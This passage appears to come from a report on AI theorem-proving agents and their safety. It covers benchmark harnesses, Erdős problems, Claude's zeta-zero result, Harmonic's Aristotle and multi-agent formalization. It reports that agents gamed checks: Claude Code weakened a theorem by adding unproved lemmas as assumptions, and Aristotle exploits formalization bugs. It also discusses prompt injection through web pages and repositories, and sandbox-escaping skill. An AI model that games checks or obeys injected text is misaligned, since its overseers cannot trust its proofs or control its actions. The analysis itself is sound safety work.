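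In early tests, models also often reported failure after using very little of their budget. Arnal and colleagues therefore made the harness reject such a report if the agent had used less than a tenth of its budget, and reply: "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet." Across the nine models, the harness sent agents back to work on 835 tasks, and 118 of those runs ended in a proof. Astra found proofs after 12 of its 13 rejected reports, while Opus 4.8 found none after its 134.

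Instrumental convergence predicts that a system with an unfinished task will value having more time and computing power. Yet in 1,369 failed runs, these agents exhausted their budget only 42 times and gave up in the rest. This is mild evidence that current models have no strong drive to keep going when they can't find a proof. It is weaker evidence about models trained in such a harness. About one in seven of the rejected reports led to a proof, so training that rewards only proofs would probably teach a model to give up less readily. Requena and colleagues already encourage persistence by telling their model never to give up and that it can prove everything it receives.

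### Claude Code without its shell

Arnal and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on all 341 tasks in their own simple harness and again in Claude Code. They let Claude Code use its file tools and the benchmark's Lean tools, but switched off its shell, web access and subagents. Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the simple harness. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the simple harness, a split that would often arise by chance if the two harnesses were equally good.

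In 18 of those 20 cases, both versions followed the same mathematical plan and the simple harness stopped with one or two gaps left. Claude Code also cost less on the 20 tasks, with a median of $56 against $120. Arnal and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's instructions, its way of compacting conversations or Opus 5's training with these tools could explain the difference. They can't tell which, because Anthropic doesn't reveal enough about any of them.

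None of these experiments measures what the shell adds, because Liu and colleagues report only runs with a shell and Arnal and colleagues report only runs without one. The near tie shows only that a strong agent can build hundreds of lines of new theory without a shell.

### Putting a person or a planner in charge of permissions

*OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives one model, the planner, eight possible actions, such as starting workers, writing notes, and submitting a proof. A worker sees only the task it receives, and a separate verifier criticises the result without seeing the worker's reasoning. Another action searches the literature online, and a setting called isolation mode removes it. With a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, the system proved 57.3% of 185 undergraduate theorems using the open model Kimi K2.5. The same model proved 36.8% in a single long conversation with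 no limit on Lean checks. The planner can start copies of the model and still meet the condition of a fixed budget if all of them draw on the same allowance.

OpenProver also has a manual mode, in which a person approves each set of the planner's actions before the system runs them. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a mathematician edit the proof, change the plan, or refuse a tool call while the agent is working. Each subagent has its own list of tools and limit on turns. In the paper's one case study, a mathematician guided GPT-5.5 to a proof of an identity about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to confirm a definition or an approach. In one, the mathematician pointed out that a subagent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. The paper includes no controlled comparison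 with other systems.

Asking a person to approve each tool call is unlikely to work as a general safeguard, because agents make too many calls. On AutoformBench's 72 problems, Sol made about 150 calls to Lean and Loogle per run and Gemini about 300, not counting file operations. A mathematician interested in the proof will read some of these, but nobody will read them all for every theorem. Patel and colleagues' second interface, which formalizes theorems marked in a LaTeX document, already runs without a person approving each call.

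### What a short list of tools would cost

If the aim is to prove a given statement, a developer could remove most of these tools and lose little. An agent needs at least one way to run Lean, and weaker models also need notes or compaction. Library search helps slightly. The textbook's proof hardly helps on AutoformBench, where Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without. Advice from another model is the exception, since it raised the number of Putnam problems Numina's agent solved from four to eleven. Its value may depend on how good the main model is at mathematics, and Numina used an earlier model than Opus 5.

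Limiting a prover's tools loses more outside the proof than within it. Liu and colleagues chose a coding agent partly because it can do the other work in a formalization project, and because they can replace the model or add a tool without redesigning anything. A shell makes it easier to reorganise files, install a library or repair a broken project. Developers also save effort by using a product that Anthropic maintains. These practical and commercial reasons will often outweigh a safety argument that most developers of provers have never had to consider.

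A short tool list also adds less safety than it appears to. Sol's improvised compile command shows that running Lean already gives an agent some of the powers of a shell, so a developer needs a sandbox whether or not the agent has a shell. Inside a good sandbox, a shell adds little risk, as with Python. Tools that reach outside the sandbox matter more. By that measure, the AutoformBench agent is more closed than the minimal agent, because none of its many tools reaches the web, while one of the minimal agent's two tools does.

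Claude Opus 4.5, unlike AlphaProof, can write emails and operate a computer whether or not it is connected to Lean. The two harnesses allowed the same model very different actions. A developer could turn one prover into the other in an afternoon by editing a configuration, without any training, and the proofs would not show the change.

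## Research agents that read the literature and attack open problems

A search of Mathlib returns theorems that a prover can cite. A search of the mathematical literature can also return methods that worked on similar problems, partial results, and sometimes a complete answer. These matter little for a Putnam problem, which needs only standard tools, but a great deal for an open problem. Calling a problem open means claiming that nobody has published a solution, and a search can find an obscure paper that contains one.

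### Problems that were only thought to be open

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, scattered across papers and talks. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website. By August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The list became a popular target for AI systems.

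SiliconANGLE (2026) recalls that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that solved them, and Bloom had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

The finds were still useful because people had wasted effort on Erdős problems that turned out to have known answers, as the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Sawhney and Sellke also report finding published partial progress on ten other problems and correcting a misprint in the statement of another. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) invites readers to look for more Erdős problems "that were solved before they were posted".

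The clearest count of new proofs versus old answers covers 13 problems from Bloom's list. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, reports that the researchers classified five as seemingly new solutions that AI found on its own. They found earlier solutions to the other eight in the literature.

A community wiki keeps a much larger record, with data through June 2026. The survey gives two slightly different counts for each category, shown here as a range.

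| What AI contributed | Count |
|---|---|
| Solution with little human help, no comparable literature found | 57–61 |
| Solution with little human help, comparable literature found afterwards | 24–25 |
| Solution with little human help, building on known literature | 37–38 |
| Work in which people played a significant part | 116–132 |
| Literature search | 77–84 |

Comparable literature existed for about half of the results in the first three rows. A "comparable" paper may only prove something similar, so those results aren't necessarily copies. But a reader who hears that AI has solved an open problem should ask who searched for earlier solutions, and how thoroughly.

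On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős Problem 728 by Harmonic's Aristotle. KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier answers to problems that AI had supposedly solved, then looked for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known, but concedes that nobody can prove that no such solution exists. Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully assembled collection of open research problems, had to drop one about groups because the answer was already in print.

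Lean can't check whether a proof is new or whether the formal statement expresses the question Erdős meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, a Lean library of open problems that Google DeepMind maintains, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed the nine in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that they belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. For one of the others it had proved only a variant of the question, and for another it had settled two of three parts. The last depended on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

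A developer who wants an agent to do research therefore has strong reasons to let it read papers. The agent needs them to learn what is already known and what the question is.

### Sixty-eight problems and no internet

It is hard to tell from announcements of solved problems how often AI fails. Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, addresses this with a fixed list of 68 conjectures. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

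Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It disproved Problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved Problem 126 in 16 hours for $247, for a score of 2 out of 68. The other four models were OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would, so a model might find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still score nothing. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long. A later formalization took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked.

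Astra also disproved Problem 1, which Erdős posed around 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 subsets, all with different sums, and its largest number is 8, half of 2⁴. The subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7} also all have different sums, but its largest number is 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Before Astra, the best constructions had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, provided *n* is large enough.

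That result doesn't count towards the score, because it cost $405. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom had measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half of Astra's. They corrected the scores afterwards, but during the run a tool that reports the remaining budget showed Astra about $140 left when it had already spent the full $300. Astra paced its work by these figures. Even in a test this closed, a prover that can plan around its budget has some information besides mathematics.

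In further attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved three more conjectures, bringing its total to five. Each of the three cost more than $300, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Extra computing power helped most on the problems Astra couldn't solve cheaply, as the earlier arithmetic about budgets suggests, but 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

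The agent ran in a container without a network connection, with a command line, Lean, Python, subagents and files for its notes. In place of the web, it had a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The copy may not have helped much, since agents with the same archive did no better than a basic agent without it on OEIS Open, an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom included the archive in case future models could use it better.

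Another sign that strong models can manage without search comes from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. After OpenAI announced ten new results by Astra in August, he said that Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the claim still needs a like-for-like public comparison.

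### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

The best record of a research agent with web access comes from Anthropic. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 holds that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%. An announcement about the hypothesis itself followed in November 2026.

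Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The work took two sessions in Claude Code and 31 million tokens of output. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, one instance of Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts, mainly to test ideas numerically.

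Anthropic describes Sumner's messages as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic's longer account, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, gives him a larger role. He told the coordinator to pursue every step of a plan it had labelled partly a moonshot, then asked for more ideas when nearly all the attempts had failed. One of the new ideas led to a proof that half the zeros lie on the line. He then wrote "Push it to 2/3". These messages contained no mathematics, but the work would probably have stopped earlier without them.

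The proof that at least half the zeros lie on the line came from a subagent called E2. The coordinator had asked it to prove an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line, using a matrix (a square table of numbers) computable from either the prime numbers or the zeros. The plan was to count the matrix's negative eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches space in certain directions. E2 found no negative ones, so the plan was useless, but it then realized it could count the positive ones instead.

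Suppose that a stretch of the function contains *N* zeros, with *s* distinct zeros on the line and *p* mirror-image pairs off it. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each pair off it. The calculation from primes gives at least about ¾*N* positive eigenvalues, so *s* + *p* ≥ ¾*N*. But each pair uses up two zeros, so *s* + 2*p* ≤ *N*. Therefore

$$s=2(s+p)-(s+2p)\;\ge\;2\cdot\tfrac34N-N=\tfrac12N$$

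A second subagent replaced the counting step with an inequality that also uses the sizes of the eigenvalues. The new inequality gives *s* ≥ 4*N* − 2*N* − (4/3)*N*, which is two thirds of *N*. The 4*N* comes from the sum of the eigenvalues, the (4/3)*N* from the sum of their squares, and the 2*N* from the total number of zeros. A better choice of matrix raises the bound to 67.25% of *N*.

The annotated transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows that E2 worked for three hours and 34 minutes and made 53 tool calls, none of which used the network. The argument needed a difficult estimate about primes, which E2 supplied from memory. It also recalled the surnames of four mathematicians who had published something similar, but no paper titles.

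Reviewer subagents, each assigned to attack one part of the argument, then searched online for the four names, found the paper and confirmed that it contained the estimate. Another subagent, which read the literature in full, found no earlier proof of the same result and learned that two mathematicians had recently described a closely related step as an open problem. According to Anthropic, downloaded papers influenced the wording of one theorem but supplied no step of the proof.

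The literature was more useful in other parts of the project. One subagent explained a numerical pattern using a mechanism from papers it had downloaded, and credited the papers. Another downloaded a published table of estimates about zeros and the software behind it, and noticed that the software omitted a 1979 lemma. Adding the lemma improved the table slightly.

There are reasons to treat these accounts with caution. Claude wrote the longer one from the logs, without human editing, and nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it. The transcript omits the model's private reasoning. The accounts are also inconsistent. According to the announcement, subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, while the longer account gives 54 as the number of further papers fetched for work unrelated to the result. And the logs don't record what Claude had learned in training,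 which evidently included most of the relevant theory.

The theorem itself has better support. Working with Eric Easley of Anthropic, Claude formalized all five main theorems in Lean, using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The proofs pass Comparator, a checker from Lean's developers. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, thanks two specialists who read the manuscript, Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston. Such checking was important because one of Claude's own reviewers had put the chance that the two-thirds result held at only about 40%. The result doesn't bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis closer. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the mathematician James Maynard sees "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis.

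### What the open web adds to mathematical inputs

A search of a frozen library keeps a prover's inputs mathematical, since a query *q* always returns the same text *L*(*q*). On the web, the answer also depends on the state of the world *w*, and the query affects the world in turn. With *s* again standing for everything the prover has read and proved, one search does this:

$$\text{library: } (s,w)\to(s+L(q),\;U(w))\qquad\quad \text{web: } (s,w)\to(s+R(q,w),\;U(w,q))$$

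The new term *R*(*q*, *w*) lets in facts unrelated to the theorem. A prover working on FrontierMath Erdős with web access could find Epoch's code for running the test and published solutions to some of the problems. It could also look up known bugs in its own proof checker, or news about the company that runs it. Most of this would be useless for an honest proof, but some of it would help a system trying to pass the test without one.

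Web pages can also contain instructions. A language model receives its task and its search results as text, so it may follow a sentence in a web page as if its user had written it. The possible harm depends on the agent's other tools. An agent that can only send tactics to Lean might waste its run. Claude's subagents had a shell, so if one of them had followed a web page's instruction to run a command, it could have affected the machine it was working on.

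The term *U*(*w*, *q*) describes what each query sends out. The reviewers' searches for four surnames revealed little, but the agent can put any text into a query, including an unpublished proof or the contents of a file.

A general language model still knows a lot about the world without web access. Claude's coordinator correctly typed the catalogue number of a 2014 preprint from memory, and a model with that much recall also knows a lot about computers, companies and people. Without the web it lacks current information, especially about its own situation, but a shell supplies some of that. E2 never went online, yet Anthropic had to remove references to other processes running on the same machine before publishing its transcript.

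The natural way to address the worry about the web is to give the agent a fixed, read-only archive of papers, as Epoch did. An archive inside the sandbox behaves like the frozen library in the formula above. No query leaves the sandbox, nobody can change a page in response to what the agent does, and limiting the archive to mathematics papers keeps out most other facts. A paper could still contain a hidden instruction, but one written in 2022 is unlikely to target an agent built in 2026. The archive therefore removes most of live search's effect on the condition of mathematical inputs and all of its effect on the condition of closed actions.

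The drawback of an archive is that it goes out of date. Epoch's copy ends too early to include the 2023 preprint that Claude's reviewers found or the 2025 open problem that the literature subagent found. A newer copy would fix this for finding proofs, but it couldn't fully settle whether a result is new, since another team may have published the same theorem last week. A person or a separate agent can check whether the result is new after the proof is finished, as KoishiChan did for Problem 728.

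Anthropic's project came close to this division of labour, with some agents offline and others searching, but it didn't isolate the two groups from each other. Although the coordinator never went online, it read the literature subagent's report and put some of its contents into the instructions for later agents. A developer who wants to keep web text away from an offline prover therefore has to control both its network connection and what other agents write to it.

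## Aristotle Agent: day-long runs, code repositories and software

At the 2025 olympiad, Harmonic's staff translated the problems into Lean before Aristotle started on them. The company has since turned Aristotle into a product that does more of the work itself. Harmonic admitted a first group of outside users that October, opened the service to everyone in January 2026, and launched Aristotle Agent in March. A user can describe a problem in plain English, and the agent writes both the Lean statement and the proof. It can also "work and edit files directly inside your Lean project or code repository", according to Harmonic's *The AI agent that proves software correct*.

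A developer guide from the company Eco includes one command that submits a whole project folder with the instruction "Fill in all sorries" and another that turns a mathematics paper into a Lean file. A run can last up to 24 hours without human intervention. Since the commands send the work to Harmonic, the agent presumably edits a copy and sends back the result, much like the AutoformBench agent, which could change only one folder. But Harmonic's product page doesn't mention a sandbox or whether the agent can use the internet, so a customer can't tell from it how restricted the agent is.

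The agent's inputs are less mathematical than before. A code repository holds comments, configuration files and text from everyone who has contributed to it, and any of these could contain a hidden instruction, as a web page can.

The agent still doesn't set its own budget. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a forum thread that Sharpe (2026) started, a user posted the message that the service returned when a run reached its limit. The message advised submitting the unfinished file again as a starting point. The prover couldn't extend its own run, but its work could carry over to a new one, as can anything the agent writes into a repository. At first, users couldn't stop a run early. In *Discussion thread for Aristotle API*, which Kudryashov (2025) started for Harmonic, a user asked how to end a search that had been running for over twelve hours on a theorem that was probably false, and a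 Harmonic employee replied that there was no way to do so yet.

### One prompt and eight hours

Harmonic advertises "every output backed by a machine-checked proof", but *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) describes an output whose main theorem had no proof. Lau had given Aristotle the Grasshopper problem, the one on which contestants at the 2009 olympiad scored lowest. A grasshopper makes *n* jumps to the right, each of a different length. There are *n* − 1 forbidden points, none of them where its last jump ends. The task is to prove that some order of the jumps avoids every forbidden point.

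Suppose the jumps are 1, 2 and 4, and the forbidden points are 1 and 3. In that order, the grasshopper lands on 1, 3 and 7. Swapping the first two jumps changes only the first landing, which gives 2, 3 and 7. Then swapping the last two jumps gives 2, 6 and 7, which avoids both forbidden points.

Aristotle's attempt starts from the order of jumps in which the allowed landings have the largest sum. If the grasshopper lands on a forbidden point, then swapping the jump that took it there with the next one must land it on another forbidden point, because otherwise the swap would raise the sum. Aristotle proved this in Lean, along with three supporting lemmas. To reach a contradiction, it still had to show that these swaps produce at least *n* different forbidden points. It did not prove this step, and closed the main theorem with `sorry`.

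Lau sent one prompt, which asked for "a complete proof, not just a sketch", and describes no further guidance. The run took about eight hours, a third of the advertised maximum. Aristotle wrote the Lean statement itself, in a slightly more general form than the original problem. Its closing summary listed the theorem as unproved and identified the missing step, but someone who only checked that the file compiled might have missed the failure. One very hard problem can't show how often Aristotle succeeds, but this run shows that the advertised guarantee covers only the parts of a file without `sorry`.

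### Wrong statements and a missing one

*Euclean* (2026), a geometry project by researchers at Tsinghua University, Microsoft Research and elsewhere, used a language model to translate problems into Lean, then ran Aristotle on 100 random translations. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unsettled. The other 56 were excluded because Aristotle refuted them, they had some other counterexample, or a translation error had made them trivial. Aristotle proved 57% of the remaining 44.

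The researchers were testing their translations, and their short account of the trial doesn't give running times or mention human guidance. They also don't say which version of Aristotle they used, so the result may not apply to the agent. Some of the 25 proved statements may also be mistranslations, since graduate students who checked 180 problems from a companion set judged the first translation faithful for only 49% of them.

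Kudryashov, who works for Harmonic and helps maintain Mathlib, warned early users that "Aristotle is happy to exploit bugs in your formalizations." He advised them to be suspicious of a very short proof of a difficult theorem, because Aristotle might have found a contradiction in their assumptions.

One report from January 2026 looks worse than that. Timothy Chow wrote in Sharpe's thread that he had submitted a file with a single `sorry`, asking for a proof of the simplest case of his own conjecture. In the file that came back, the `sorry` had gone, and so had the statement and some of its definitions. Four days later he tried again and it worked. He thought he had probably submitted the wrong version of his file the first time, so the episode is poor evidence that Aristotle deletes what it can't prove. Another user waited a few hours and received the original file unchanged. Both reports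 predate the agent, which has more opportunity to alter a statement because it can edit the files around it. (Developers can detect such changes by comparing the final statement with the one they set.)

### Fifty hours of supervision

In the fullest record of Aristotle at work, another agent assigned its tasks. Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, describes ten days in March 2026 spent formalizing a new theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles. The theorem says that, under certain assumptions, a steady-state plasma has the same density and temperature everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field. Google's Gemini wrote the proof in English, and Claude Code turned it into Lean, sending hard lemmas to Aristotle.

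Aristotle received 220 submissions. It proved 111 and disproved 28, returned 66 with a `sorry` still in place, and failed on 15. The finished project has 10,445 lines of Lean and no `sorry`. Ilin wrote none of the code but sent 229 prompts, roughly one for every 76 tool calls, and estimates about 50 hours of active supervision.

When Claude Code couldn't prove a lemma, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's assumptions, and many of the prompts dealt with this habit. Lean accepts the result because the theorem is true with the extra assumption, but anything can be proved this way by eventually assuming the conclusion. Within four days the theorem had 42 assumptions. Ilin repeatedly told the agent to mark the gap with `sorry` instead, and the final version has 12. Ilin's *Clawristotle* (2026), the project's public summary, gives the goal as "an honest formalization of the main theorem",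 not a file with no gaps. Even so, an expert reviewer found an error in a definition after the work was finished.

Claude Code also ran for long periods without instructions. Ilin set up a loop that started every ten minutes, criticised the code, tried to fill gaps, sent lemmas to Aristotle and merged the results. It ran 122 times, often overnight, and could alert Ilin by phone message.

In this project, Aristotle came close to being the closed prover in the safety argument because it took in a lemma and returned a proof or a counterexample. Claude Code had the shell, the messages and the long-term plan. Aristotle Agent combines the two roles in one product, which brings the risk that it will get past a difficult theorem by changing the theorem's assumptions. Ilin's supervision kept such changes in check, and Lau's run shows what Aristotle produced from one prompt. Neither project was a day-long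 unattended run that finished a large piece of work.

### From theorems to programs

Harmonic began testing Aristotle on software before it launched the agent. To prove that a program is correct, someone first has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. It usually has a precondition *P*, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition *Q*, which relates the input to the output. For a program *g*, the theorem is then

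$$\forall x,\;\; P(x)\rightarrow Q(x,\,g(x))$$

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports results on VERINA, a benchmark of small programs with specifications from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta. Of 189 theorems stating that a program meets its specification, Aristotle proved 160 and refuted 23. One refuted theorem concerned a program that finds the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. The postcondition required numbers with equal counts to appear in order of first occurrence, so for the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 and *k* = 2, the answer had to be 4, then 1. The program broke this rule, presumably by putting 1 first. Harmonic blames the specification, since either order is a reasonable answer. Aristotle can show that the program and the specification disagree, but a person has to decide which to change.

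Axiom Math reported a similar step. Its prover learned from proofs of mathematical problems and then scored well on a standard test of code verification, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that mathematical skill spreads to other subjects. But code verification is close to mathematics, because a theorem about a program is still a theorem in Lean, so the result is little evidence about whether a prover would learn to manipulate people.

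In October 2026, Soni reported for Reuters that Harmonic had extended Aristotle to programs in C, the language of much low-level software, and to chip designs in Verilog. Chipmakers including Nvidia are testing it, according to the magazine Inc. Russia, though Nvidia has also invested in Harmonic. Proving something about a C program in Lean requires a description in Lean of how C behaves. The proof applies to the running program only if that description matches what the compiler and the processor do.

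### Software for a fusion reactor

Soni also reported that DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, had used Aristotle to rebuild part of its reactor-control software. The work took four hours, and the human input was one research paper and a 254-word prompt. DIII-D's reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. According to *Current State of DIII-D Plasma Control System*, the control system uses real-time measurements to continually adjust the machine, regulating the plasma's shape, position and performance.

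The claim comes from the laboratory itself and appears in a short news report about Harmonic's announcement. Soni doesn't say which part Aristotle rebuilt, what it proved about the code, how engineers tested the code, or whether the code has ever controlled a plasma. Four hours is impressive if the result was correct and the part was substantial, but the report doesn't include enough detail to judge either.

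Even so, DIII-D's case differs in kind from checking an existing C program, where the agent returns a proof or a counterexample and the program that runs is the one people wrote. When the agent rebuilds software, its output is the program itself. Any proof of a theorem will do for someone who only needs the theorem, but two programs that meet the same specification can behave very differently.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A second requirement, that the output contain the same numbers as the input, rules this out. But a C program could return the right list and also send a copy to another computer, unless the specification forbids that too. The agent writing the program decides everything the specification leaves out. Even if its actions during the run are confined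 to a folder, the code it leaves there can affect things outside the folder once someone runs it.

### The same skill finds flaws

Soni's report also says that researchers had recently used "the technology" to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. More detailed accounts credit other systems, although Soni's wording suggests that Aristotle found the bugs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found an exploitable flaw in August. Another firm, Wiz, made an independent discovery, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* also reports. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Wiz used its own models.

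PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying weakness since 2024 but had found neither a fix nor a way to exploit it. Calif found an attack within two weeks. The AI didn't work alone, because a person chose where to look, according to a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Details leaked before the fix was ready, and attackers made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed a few weeks later.

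The PHP case is therefore not direct evidence about Aristotle, but finding flaws is close to what a prover does when it refutes a theorem. To refute the claim that no input makes a program write outside its own memory, a prover finds an input that does, and an attacker would want the same input. Aristotle has searched for counterexamples since its olympiad version. Turning such an input into a working attack takes further skill, as the two years of failed attempts on PHP suggest.

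Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of how much proof-like reasoning helps find bugs. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 known bugs in four open-source projects using four methods. In one, the model tried to prove in ordinary language that the code was correct, since a gap in the argument can reveal a bug. The others included fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, and symbolic execution, which works out which inputs would reach each part of the code. In half of the trials, the researchers also gave the model the rule that the buggy code broke.

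| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

With the rule supplied, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading code for symbolic execution, but the software confirmed only two. Some models may have remembered bugs from training, since Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing the code. With that caveat, trying to prove the code correct worked best when the model was given the rule for correct behavior, and worse than ordinary reading when it had to guess the rule. These proofs were informal, so the test doesn't show how a Lean prover would do.

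The skill matters to the safety argument in two ways. First, a customer could misuse the system by pointing it at someone else's software. This doesn't require the prover to have goals of its own, and restricting the prover's tools doesn't help much if the customer can carry out the attack. Second, the prover's own sandbox is software and has bugs too. In a separate round of testing, Anthropic's researchers found an undisclosed flaw in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the core of the operating system runs them. A system that is good at finding such flaws is harder to confine, whether or not it is disposed to try to escape.

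Nothing suggests that Aristotle has attacked its own sandbox. But the old safety argument depended on a prover's skill being useless outside mathematics, and that is no longer true of a prover that works on C programs.

### Whether proofs make the software safer

People who work on verified software draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If AI can find flaws quickly, defenders need a way to remove all of them. Testing can't provide one because it covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof covers every input. According to Sundararajan, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that formal verification of more than 100 open-source libraries had found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months.

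Unlike ordinary AI-written code, a program with a proof also requires no trust in the system that wrote it. If engineers specify that the current in a magnet must stay below some limit, and the kernel accepts a proof that the program obeys this limit, then the limit holds even if the program came from a system with bad intentions.

However, much depends on the specification. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write it before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers can't anticipate everything users will do. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his firm had spent millions on formal verification and then found further flaws by testing the verified code. He added that a proof gives no protection against hardware failures. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that using AI to write specifications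 can create a false sense of security.

Their warning applies to an agent that receives a short prompt and returns a whole program. If the agent also writes the specification, the kernel confirms only that the program does what the agent decided it should do. Ilin's project ran into the same problem with assumptions, and catching it took a mathematician's constant attention. So checking existing code against a human-written specification is probably a clear gain for safety, provided that someone handles the counterexamples as confidentially as any other vulnerability. For a rebuilt control system, engineers themselves would have to write the limits that matter and reread them after the agent finishes editing.

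## Teams of agents that prove theorems for days

Ilin spent about fifty hours supervising a coding agent while it formalized a theorem about plasma. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a far harder one, Fermat's Last Theorem, with much less supervision. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has led a project to formalize a proof. The project has funding until 2029 and for now assumes some deep results from the 1980s. The Claude agents finished in 11 days and assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

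### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic, which published the proof in September, reports that several earlier attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members built the platform that eventually worked, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Neither account gives the number or duration of the attempts. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate, came from these attempts.

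In similar projects, an agent can hold only a small part of the work in its context, so it depends on notes about the rest, and those notes go out of date as other agents work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with telling many agents to replace each `sorry` in a shared set of files. Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed file, and the agents' edits interfere with one another. Earlier teams sent all changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck once thousands of agents were working.

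Slides by Meta (2026) on its project, which formalized 26 textbooks, list two ways individual agents got stuck. Some tried the same strategy over and over, and others gave up as soon as they found that the library lacked something they needed. Giving up early would have prevented the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof uses whole areas of number theory that Mathlib didn't cover.

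### A graph of statements

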